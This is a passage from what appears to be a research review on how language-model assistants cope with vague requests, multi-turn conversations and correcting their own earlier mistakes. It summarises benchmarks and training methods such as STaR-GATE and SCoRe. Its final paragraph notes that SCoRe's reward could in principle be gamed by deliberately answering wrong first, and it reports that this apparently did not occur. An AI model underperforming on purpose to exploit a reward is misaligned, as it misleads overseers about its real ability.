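Guessing matters more when an assistant works for a long time before reporting back. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that search the literature and write long reports, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. To find out what people leave out, they compared the first and final versions of questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent. The final versions most often added a limit on scope, such as a period or a population (45% of cases), or a precise technical term (37%). The team then removed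 this kind of information from benchmark questions and scored the reports against what the complete questions required.

Scores fell, especially when several details were missing, but the citations stayed as accurate as before. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing a gap. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, scores fell more for reports that stated an assumption than for the others, possibly because agents notice only the worst gaps.

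A question without its time limit can still be a reasonable, broader question, and the agents can't tell from it that the user wanted something narrower. Wen and colleagues also left out commercial research products whose search steps they couldn't inspect. Some of those products now ask questions before they start work, so the results may not apply to them.

### Teaching a model what to ask

A model that rarely asks needs to learn which questions are worth asking as well as when to ask them. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, worked on the first of these. They gave GPT-4 a request together with a description of the person making it, and GPT-4 wrote an ideal reply for that person. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, saw only the request. It held ten short conversations with a simulated user who knew the description, asking up to three questions in each. The best conversation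 was the one that made the ideal reply most probable, that is, the one with the highest

log p(g | t, s),

where g is the ideal reply, t the request, s the conversation, and p the probability according to the original model. Mistral then trained on the questions from the best conversations, and the process began again.

After two rounds of training, the model's replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. However, training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering and risked making it just keep asking. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by adding the model's own final replies to the training examples. Using GPT-4's ideal replies instead made the model invent facts about the user, because those replies included details it had never asked for. The model also doesn't learn when to stop asking, because the researchers fixed the number of questions in each conversation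 and did not penalize the model for asking.

Zhang and colleagues, whose labels based on the next turn improved the choice of question, also trained models to decide whether to ask at all. They used the same kind of label to rank a direct answer against several clarifying questions. Ties went to the direct answer, so a question had to do better than the direct answer to justify the extra turn.

This worked only modestly. The Llama 2 version asked a question 56% of the time and scored 24.3 for the quality of its final answers, against 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. The earlier version, which always asked, had scored 32.8. The selective model's decisions matched human judgements of which queries were ambiguous only slightly more often than chance (53.7% against 52.1%). It was better at not asking about clear questions it could already answer. That may be the more useful skill,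 since resolving an ambiguity helps little if the model can't use the result.

*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar weakness in two other small models. Fine-tuning quickly taught them when to ask, but their final answers were much less accurate than their decisions about whether to ask, even when those decisions were right.

A more recent approach, from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, starts from an explicit value for each question. Let h be the conversation so far, a the question, o the user's answer, y the final result and U(y) its usefulness to the user. Then the value of asking is

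V(a | h) = E_o[max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max_y E[U(y) | h],

or the best expected result after hearing the answer minus the best expected result without it. In the recipe example this is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, if we ignore the cost of the turn and the user's chance to correct a wrong guess. Over a series of questions the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the usefulness of the final result minus what the assistant could have achieved from the request alone. That last quantity is fixed. Training can therefore reward the final result and let the model work out which questions contribute to it, provided the model makes good use of the answers.

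Pranav M R and colleagues applied this to image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from the assistant, and rewarded it for the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. When it couldn't ask any, training made no real difference, so the improvement came from asking questions, not from better guessing. But when the trained model could choose when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early.

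### Whether users mind

One objection to having assistants ask more questions is that people come to them for answers, and needless questions are annoying. It's easy to make a model ask too much. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts carefully and not overdo them, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, far above the 27.9% rate for humans. Its clarification requests coincided with the human ones slightly less often than expected by chance.

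Pranav M R and colleagues tested their trained assistant on 76 people, who described a photograph and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. Participants could answer up to 15 questions and believed that a bonus depended on the result, but in half of the rounds they answered three or fewer. Users probably won't be much more patient than that with an assistant.

But the same participants did better with the assistant that asked better questions. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per round, compared with 4.9 for the untrained model, finished sooner (440 seconds against 534), and got images closer to the photograph. The questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total despite answering fewer times. Participants had the photograph in front of them and always knew what they wanted. Someone with a half-formed idea might find the same questions much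 harder.

Users also rate being asked questions fairly favourably. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions before recommending an option. These participants felt better understood, were somewhat more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7), and mostly didn't find the questions an extra effort. However, the researchers had selected the questions for relevance, and they cite earlier work in which poor questions made searching harder. The evidence is therefore mostly against the objection when the assistant asks a small number of good questions, but the objection holds for bad ones.

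Asking questions also had a less obvious drawback in their experiment. Some recommendations broke a requirement that the user had stated, for example by proposing a lock that would arrive after the installation deadline. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for other participants, and spent less time reading. They were more likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

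Part of this difference is harmless, because the questions let the assistant tailor its recommendations to people's preferences, which left them fewer other reasons to request changes. The drop in how often people pointed out the planted fault, from 38% to 30%, could be chance. But if the drop is real, a reward based on satisfaction at the end of a conversation would have the same weakness here as with Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant. It would partly reward the reassurance that questions give, even when the recommendation that follows is wrong.

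## How much performance drops when a task is spread over several turns

A wrong guess does little harm if the assistant drops it as soon as the user supplies the missing detail. To test whether assistants do this, researchers give a model the same task once in a single message and once in pieces over several turns, then compare the results. Most of this work builds on an experiment in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025).

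### Splitting an instruction into pieces

The researchers started with instructions from existing tests, where each instruction gives all the information at once. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

The split version has five pieces. In the first, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then adds, one at a time, that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours, and will then have to change its answer.

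GPT-4o proposed the splits and the researchers corrected them by hand. The first piece always gives the overall aim, and together the pieces contain everything in the original. Each model then received the instructions in three ways:

- *Full*: the original instruction in one message.
- *Concatenated*: all the pieces in one message, as a list.
- *Spread out*: at most one piece per turn.

The difference between the full and concatenated scores measures the effect of rewording the instruction, and the difference between the concatenated and spread-out scores measures the effect of giving it over several turns.

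In the spread-out condition, a user simulator (GPT-4o-mini) chose the piece of the task that best fitted the conversation at each turn and rephrased it. Nobody told the assistant that more information would follow. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the simulator ran out of pieces. This rule gives the spread-out condition an advantage, because the assistant could make several attempts there but only one when the whole task came in a single message.

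The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. With 600 instructions, 15 models and ten runs of each combination, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations.

### Average results and reliability

The ten runs of an instruction give ten scores between 0 and 100. Laban and colleagues summarise the scores S₁, …, S_N with three measures:

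mean performance P̄ = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N,

aptitude A = the 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability U = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile.

They then average each measure over all instructions.

Suppose ten runs score 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90. The mean is 60, the aptitude is 90 and the unreliability is 90 − 20 = 70. A model that scores 60 every time has the same mean, but its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0.

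On four of the six tasks a run can only pass (100) or fail (0), so aptitude and unreliability change abruptly. Any number of passes from two to eight in ten gives an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model goes from passing every time to passing seven times in ten, its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100 and its aptitude doesn't change. Aptitude falls only on instructions where the model almost never succeeds.

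Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces than when it came all at once, with scores falling by 39% on average. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 97% to 73% on Python functions and from 93% to 46% on database queries. The models could usually still do the task, but often failed to. Aptitude, measured by their good runs, fell by 16%, while unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction, rose by 112% to about 50 points.

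Rewording explains little of this, because scores on the concatenated pieces averaged 95.1% of the full scores. (The researchers had discarded instructions on which the concatenated score was below 80% of the full one, which probably raises this figure somewhat.)

More capable models did not clearly keep a larger share of their full score. Llama-3.1-8B kept 62.5%, GPT-4.1 kept 61.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

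In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, reliability fell as soon as an instruction came in two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference.

The drop depends on how the later pieces affect the answer. When the same two models translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores didn't fall. A model can translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones, but the last piece of the snowball problem changes the whole answer.

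### Newer models, and users who change their minds

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar comparison with several much newer models. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, adapts 414 of the code, database, tool and maths tasks from the 2025 experiment and adds users who consider changing a requirement.

In one task, the assistant has to work out how much a chef pays for 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound. Partway through, the user proposes 2 bags instead, then either accepts or rejects the change. The right answer is $150 if the user accepts it and $300 if not. In another version, the user only asks two neutral questions about the number of bags, such as why it matters.

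Only the assistant's final reply counts, which is stricter than stopping at the first correct answer. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models.

| How the user presents the task | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.73 |
| Over several turns | 55.43 |
| Over several turns, with two neutral questions | 51.00 |
| Over several turns, with a change the user accepts | 49.88 |
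| Over several turns, with a change the user rejects | 47.37 |

Scores fell by 40% when the task was spread over several turns instead of given in one message. This is close to the 39% drop reported in 2025, but the models and scoring were different, so the match is partly coincidence.

The rejected change is the most surprising case, since the user ends up wanting what they wanted at the start. When Chen and colleagues put the proposal and its rejection into a single message with the rest of the task, accuracy was 84.21%. A rejected change therefore lowered accuracy by 7.5 points in one message and 8.1 points in a conversation, so most of the drop seems to come from the difficulty of telling which statements still apply, wherever they appear.

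Many of the wrong answers fit that explanation. Of the errors that appeared only after a rejected change, 60% contained the rejected content. For example, when asked to compare two people's earnings, GPT-5.6-Luna used a pay rate that the user had just rejected. The automatic check also counted mentions of rejected content in explanations, so the rejected content probably caused fewer than 60% of these errors.

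Performance drops more when proposals are repeatedly rejected. In four fairly small open models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four neutral exchanges.

The drop varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On code, some recent models lost almost no accuracy when the task was spread over several turns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with database queries in the last column for comparison.

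| Model | Code: one message | Code: several turns | With neutral questions | With an accepted change | With a rejected change | Database: several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7-Flash | 99 | 99 | 68 | 44 | 94 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 93 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 88 | 58 | 88 | 81 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95 | 81 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 43 |
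| Gemma-4-26B | 92 | 76 | 54 | 68 | 59 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73 | 41 | 43 | 43 | 26 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 25 | 21 | 16 | 10 | 22 |

Three models lost at most three points when the code task was spread over several turns. GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also stayed at or above 85% in the other conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.7-Flash had strong results too, but Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% after two neutral questions, and 3.7-Flash fell to 44% after an accepted change. The change was always a new name for the function, so these tasks don't test how well a model can alter what a program does.

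Models have made much less progress on database queries. Seven of the eight scored between 36% and 43% in conversation, and five of them got either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks right.

 

When given each task in one message, the eight models answered between 79% and 99% of the same database tasks correctly. The similarity of such different models' scores over several turns may partly reflect the test, such as how the simulated user words each piece of the task. Lost information is an unlikely explanation, because a manual check found that 98.6% of the messages that should have delivered a piece did so.

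### What the size of the drop depends on

Users also correct themselves and move from one task to another. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) studied these cases in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They took a complete task from an existing test as the end of a conversation and invented earlier turns that could have led to it. The user might reveal details gradually, give a wrong detail and later correct it, or begin with a related task and then switch. Because every conversation ends at the original task, the original test can still score the answer.

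They tested nine models. The results for GPT-5.5 below, in percentages, are for conversations in which each kind of event happens twice.

| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Research questions | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the full task in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Corrects details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
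| Switches from related tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

There were only 50 software repairs, so a difference of a few points in that column means little. In maths and database queries, switching tasks lowered performance much more than revealing details gradually. In research questions, where the model has to search a collection of documents, revealing details gradually lowered performance the most.

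Some other models scored zero on software repairs when the task was spread over a conversation, including GPT-5.1, which scored 72% when given the task in one message. It reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by looking through files, so its zero depends a good deal on the researchers' choice of limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%.

GPT-5.5 scored three points lower in maths when details were disclosed gradually, whereas GPT-5.6-Luna scored 18 points lower in Intent-Eval on problems from the same collection. The two studies used different models and different simulated users. Tack and colleagues mostly built messages from templates that repeat every value exactly, and revealed details on two occasions. Intent-Eval instructed its simulator to act as a lazy user in a hurry, who reveals one small piece at a time. A figure such as 39% therefore depends on both the model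 and the kind of user simulated, and it could be quite different for real conversations.

The number of turns seems to matter less than what happens in them. GPT-5.1 solved 87.0% of maths problems in four-turn conversations with one event of each kind. Accuracy was 87.5% with three more turns in which the user repeated earlier messages, but 82.0% when those three turns contained further changes instead. The neutral questions in Intent-Eval did lower accuracy, possibly because they prompt the assistant to discuss the problem again.

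Wording can matter too, especially when an assistant has to look things up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model. The study split 750 questions, each requiring several facts, over multiple turns and combined ten models with seven search methods. Answers were scored by their word overlap with the correct ones.

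Spreading a question over several turns lowered this score by 11.7% when the system searched using all the user's messages, and by 16.3% when it searched using only the latest one. When it used all the messages, unreliability rose by 47% and aptitude fell by 1.9 points, which is much the same pattern as in the 2025 experiment.

The concatenated condition, however, gives a different result from 2025. Across the seven search methods, rewording the question lowered the score by an average of about 5.8 points, and spreading the reworded pieces over several turns raised it by about 0.6. A simple keyword search lost 11.7 points from the rewording and regained 5.2 over the conversation, because it could search again at each turn. The score also counts the best answer in a conversation, which gives the spread-out version more chances.

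For several of these systems, the main problem was that a casually worded question made a poor search query. But the conversations still scored 11.6 points lower when Handa and Azad compared cases in which both versions had found all the relevant passages.

### Where the conversations go wrong

Laban and colleagues proposed four causes for the drop after examining their logs. The first is that assistants answer too early. In code and maths, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the assistant gave its first full answer in the first fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

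Assistants also seem to build on their earlier answers when they should start again. On most of the tasks where the researchers measured answer length, answers grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction, perhaps because they still contained parts of earlier guesses.

A third problem is that models make less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summarising task, where new documents arrived at each turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the eighth turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns.

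On five of the six tasks, conversations in which the model's replies were shortest scored 10% to 50% higher than those in which they were longest. The researchers suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with things the user said.

These are correlations. The one for reply length is fairly convincing because it compares runs of the same model on the same instruction. The comparison of early and late answers doesn't hold the instruction constant, so differences between instructions could explain part of the result. *ICPO* provides better evidence about early answers, since training models to hold back on incomplete problems raised their accuracy in conversations.

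Restating the task is another way to test these explanations, and it may also be a remedy. Laban and colleagues tried two versions on four of the tasks. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn. In the other, the user repeated everything once, in an extra message at the end.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Spread out | Restated at every turn | Restated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
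| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The restatement at the end contains the same information as the concatenated message, yet scores were 14 to 18 points lower. The main difference is that the restatement follows a conversation containing all the assistant's earlier attempts. The gap is good evidence that the earlier conversation itself lowers performance, and it supports the researchers' advice that users gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

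Later studies found that the benefit of restating varied widely. When Tack and colleagues repeated the user's current requirements at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after a switch of task rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when given everything in one message. In the retrieval study, a restatement at the end recovered all or nearly all of the loss for three search methods that first pick out names and keywords from the question, and between 7% and 39% for the other four.

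Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem either. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on full instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversations. For GPT-4o-mini, unreliability in conversations didn't fall. Even at temperature 0, models don't always produce the same text, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

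### Whether the missing ingredient is the user's intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models struggle in conversations because it is difficult to work out what a particular user means, rather than because the models are simply unreliable. They regard early guesses as rational for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies.

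They express this by splitting the probability of a reply R, given the conversation so far C, into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C).

Here, I stands for each thing the user might intend, P(I | C) is the probability the model gives to that intention, and P(R | I) is the probability of the reply given that intention. Suppose a model understands the request 60% of the time and, when it does, carries out the task correctly 95% of the time. If a misunderstood request never leads to the right answer, the model succeeds 57% of the time, and better problem-solving could raise this to at most 60%.

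Liu and colleagues argue that when a user leaves something out, the model falls back on what an average user would want. A larger model may describe the average user more accurately, but it still lacks the detail this user left out. They conclude that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone. As evidence, they cite a nearly constant loss of about 60% across the models in the 2025 experiment. That figure appears to be the share of the score that models kept, which ranged from 50.5% to 66.1%, so the loss is similar across models but closer to 40%.

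Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers only that request. The mediator follows a few written rules, which another model derives from failed conversations paired with the full instructions that worked. The table gives average scores on code, database, tool and maths tasks.

| Model | One message | Several turns | Several turns, with mediator |
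|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(For GPT-5.2 in one message, the paper reports an average of 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered roughly 60% of the loss for each model. Simpler ways of organising the history recovered much less. With GPT-4o-mini, summarising the conversation raised the score only to 54.7, and a memory system that looks up earlier facts raised it to 56.5.

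These gains are impressive, but they count against part of the theory. The mediator uses only the conversation and some general rules, such as collecting values from the user's messages and ignoring those in the assistant's. If it can reconstruct the request, the conversation must already have contained most of the necessary information. In these tests, the conversation always contains that information by the end, because the simulated user eventually reveals every piece.

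A simpler explanation is that the mediator helps by removing the assistant's earlier attempts. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.9 with the mediator and 66.5 when the user restated the task exactly but the old conversation stayed in view. The experiments differ in some details, such as the order of the pieces, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Models can also often say what the user wants when asked. Tack and colleagues had GPT-5.1 state the user's current goal after each turn of a maths conversation. It was right 96% to 99% of the time when the user had added or corrected details, and 82% to 89% when the user had switched tasks. Misunderstanding may therefore explain much of the trouble when users switch tasks, but less of it when they only add or correct details.

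Liu and colleagues have a stronger case about the early turns. Until Jay mentions that his snowballs melt, no model of any size can take that into account. But the assistant can still either guess or ask, and training can change which it does.

Later results on code seem to weaken the claim that better models can't close the gap. In 2025, GPT-4.1 kept 75% of its score on code when the task came in pieces. In Intent-Eval, which adapts the same tasks and scores only the last reply, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 97% of their scores, and 3.7-Flash kept its full score. Changes to the test may account for some of the improvement, but smaller models still did badly on it, with Qwen3-8B, for example, keeping 56%.

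This doesn't show that scale was responsible. The newer models also had different training, and Chen and colleagues suggest that progress on coding agents may have helped. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model overall, had the highest multi-turn score on tool use (56%), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.5%. Extra reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.1 in the experiments on changing goals. Size alone may therefore not solve the problem. It is no longer plausible that training can't solve it, particularly since a self-distillation method published with Intent-Eval improved several models' scores without making them larger.

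### What tests of finished models leave open

The main results come from simulated users, who behave more simply than people do. Simulated users always reveal everything eventually, so Laban and colleagues think their results underestimate the problem. But simulated users also let wrong answers pass. A person who knows about the melting snowballs might object to "three hours" immediately, which could help the assistant recover. Real users may also say more at the start. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to reproduce a complete instruction in a chat gave all of it 34% of the time.

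The main comparisons also use finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of preference training. These models have been through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and usually several kinds of reinforcement learning, any of which might teach them to answer early or to keep building on their own mistakes. For example, fine-tuning on conversations in which users ask complete questions could have this effect even if no rater compared two replies.

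Comparing finished models can't show which training stage causes the drop, because companies change many things between models. A better test would give the same split instructions to checkpoints from before and after each stage. *ICPO* did something similar for training with verifiable rewards, and found that ordinary training of this kind raised accuracy in conversations but also made models answer too soon. For preference training, the closest evidence is still Shaikh and colleagues' work on grounding acts, which measured when models check their understanding but not whether they finish the task.

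## Recovering from mistakes made earlier in the conversation

To recover from a mistake, an assistant has to notice that something is wrong, trace the problem to something it wrote earlier, drop whatever it built on the mistake, and produce a corrected answer. The assistant in the dinner conversation noticed its mistake about the number of guests but kept the quantities based on it.

### Finding the mistake and dropping what followed

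A user's complaint shows that something is wrong, but often not what. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that takes this to mean before 6 p.m. Every flight it then suggests will be wrong. When the user turns one down, the assistant learns that the suggestion was bad, but not which of its earlier conclusions was wrong.

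Their method, Loci, estimates this from the options that each conclusion rules out. Suppose the assistant has concluded that the user wants to leave before 6 p.m., fly direct and pay under $300, and the user rejects the only flight that fits. Among the other flights, six break only the time limit, one breaks only the requirement to fly direct, and one breaks only the price limit. If exactly one conclusion is wrong, and the flights and conclusions are otherwise equally plausible, the time limit is at fault with probability 6/8, or 75%. More generally, the score for conclusion i is

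c_i = the sum of b(x) over all options x that conclusion i rules out,

where b(x) is the probability, after the rejection, that the user wants x. Loci deletes a conclusion with a high score, asks the user to confirm one with a middling score, and otherwise lets the conversation continue. In free-form conversations across four domains, it needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer than the strongest alternative. The conditions were favourable, since the method needs a finite list of options and the experiments assumed that checking a conclusion always gives the right result.

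If no one points out a mistake, the assistant has to spot it itself. *ParaRecover* (2026) tested this with agents that call software tools. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were worst at spotting redundant calls, which usually produce no error message and look like progress. Both models did better with wrong parameters, which tend to cause an explicit failure.

An assistant may notice a problem early in a conversation but gradually stop accounting for it. In some conversations in *TurnFlow* (2026), the user keeps asking for more than the available capacity allows. Models may point out the limit at first, then accommodate one request after another and end up writing a plan that can't work. When the same facts came in one message, models were more likely to refuse or suggest something feasible. Many of the benchmark's other tasks that models consistently failed also became solvable when presented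 in one message. This fits Laban and colleagues' evidence that assistants build on their earlier wrong answers, but both results come from finished models and don't show what role training plays.

### How one mistake leads to another

Pretraining is one reason to expect a language model to keep making mistakes once it has made one. It teaches the model to predict how a text continues, and the earlier part of a text is evidence about whoever wrote it. Suppose a text has a 95% chance of coming from a careful writer, who gets 1% of sums wrong, and a 5% chance of coming from a careless one, who gets half of them wrong. The chance that the first sum is wrong is about 3.5%. If it is wrong, the probability that the writer is careless rises to about 72%, and the chance that the next sum is also wrong rises to about 37%. This inference is sensible for a stranger's text, but it is harmful when the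 model itself made the error, because one accidental error then makes more errors likely.

Later training could teach a model to react differently, but in single-turn training it rarely has to continue from its own mistakes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this test, had less than an even chance of a perfect record. If a model got 99% of steps right throughout, its chance of a perfect record would not fall below even until turn 69.

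Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still below its starting level, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Conversation length was the same in each case, so the errors must have caused the extra drop.

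Length had almost no effect on very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, but they still did worse when the history contained errors. A model gets credit for adding the right number to a wrong total, so the experiment shows that old mistakes lead to new ones but doesn't test whether a model would go back and correct the total.

Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token prediction is the cause, for roughly the reason above. That is plausible, but they didn't compare checkpoints from different training stages, and the experiment provides no evidence that preference training in particular is responsible.

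Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only for tasks like this one, where the latest total is all the model needs. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma models until the extra text filled their context window, and Qwen3's reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

The effect may also matter outside artificial tasks. The researchers read annotated agent failures from three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled this effect. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a given step was a mistake.

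### Correcting oneself and correcting the user

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Some of the errors are trivial, such as "The answer is 3" in response to 1 + 1, and others are faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The measure is

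blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

On the hardest set of problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 87.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 57.6% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore about 34% (1 − 57.6/87.7). The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

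This doesn't mean that assistants overlook two thirds of the mistakes they could correct, because the models hadn't made these errors, and many were easier to spot than the errors models really make. When Tsui put mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have been unable to catch the rest.

The two conditions differ in who made the error, and also in whether the model starts a new reply or has to interrupt one already under way. Recovery in a conversation usually requires revising an earlier reply in a later turn, which may be easier than interrupting a reply.

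Still, the models clearly had an ability they weren't using. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on.

Tsui also measured how the internal activity of two smaller models differed between the two conditions. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct their own errors more often. When the shift was strong, Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting itself, as though its own text had been a message from the user.

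The likely cause is a lack of corrections in the training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". In five ordinary post-training datasets, at least three quarters of the examples contained none. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the median example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of those examples were mathematical, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it seems to have learned a habit rather than new knowledge.

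Tsui argues that preference training also contributes, because raters favour polished replies over ones that contain a mistake and its correction. The argument is reasonable, but the experiments don't compare models before and after preference training.

Every item in this test contains an error, so a model can't lower its score by second-guessing itself. In real use, an assistant also has to recognise when its first answer was right.

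### Training on the model's own mistakes

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much this matters. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt mathematics problems twice. Between attempts, they told the model that there might be an error, but not whether there was one. The table gives percentages of all problems for the original model and three kinds of training, the last being their own method, SCoRe.

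| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

On its second attempt, the original model changed more than three right answers to wrong ones for each wrong answer it fixed, and its accuracy fell by 11.2 points. Reinforcement learning on single attempts produced the best first attempts and reduced that drop to 2.4 points. In this experiment, single-turn training didn't teach the model to recover from its mistakes, but it didn't make the model worse at recovering either.

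Fine-tuning had a different weakness, which was clearest in programming. Practice on another model's mistakes didn't carry over to the model's own. Fine-tuning raised a model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, about the same as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the models revised their own programs, the fine-tuned model's success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while that of the model trained with SCoRe rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. The test has only 164 problems, so the small fall means little, but the difference between the two models is large.

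Letting the model practise on its own mistakes isn't enough either. On the training problems, a model can score equally well by fixing its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts taught the model to repeat its first answer rather than fix it.

SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first stage, the reward depends only on the second attempt, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write, so the model can improve its score only by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α at 2, the bonus adds two points for fixing a wrong answer and subtracts two for spoiling a right one.

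Under this reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns three points in total, while two right answers earn only two, so a policy could in principle score higher by deliberately getting the first attempt wrong. This doesn't seem to have happened, since first attempts became more accurate.

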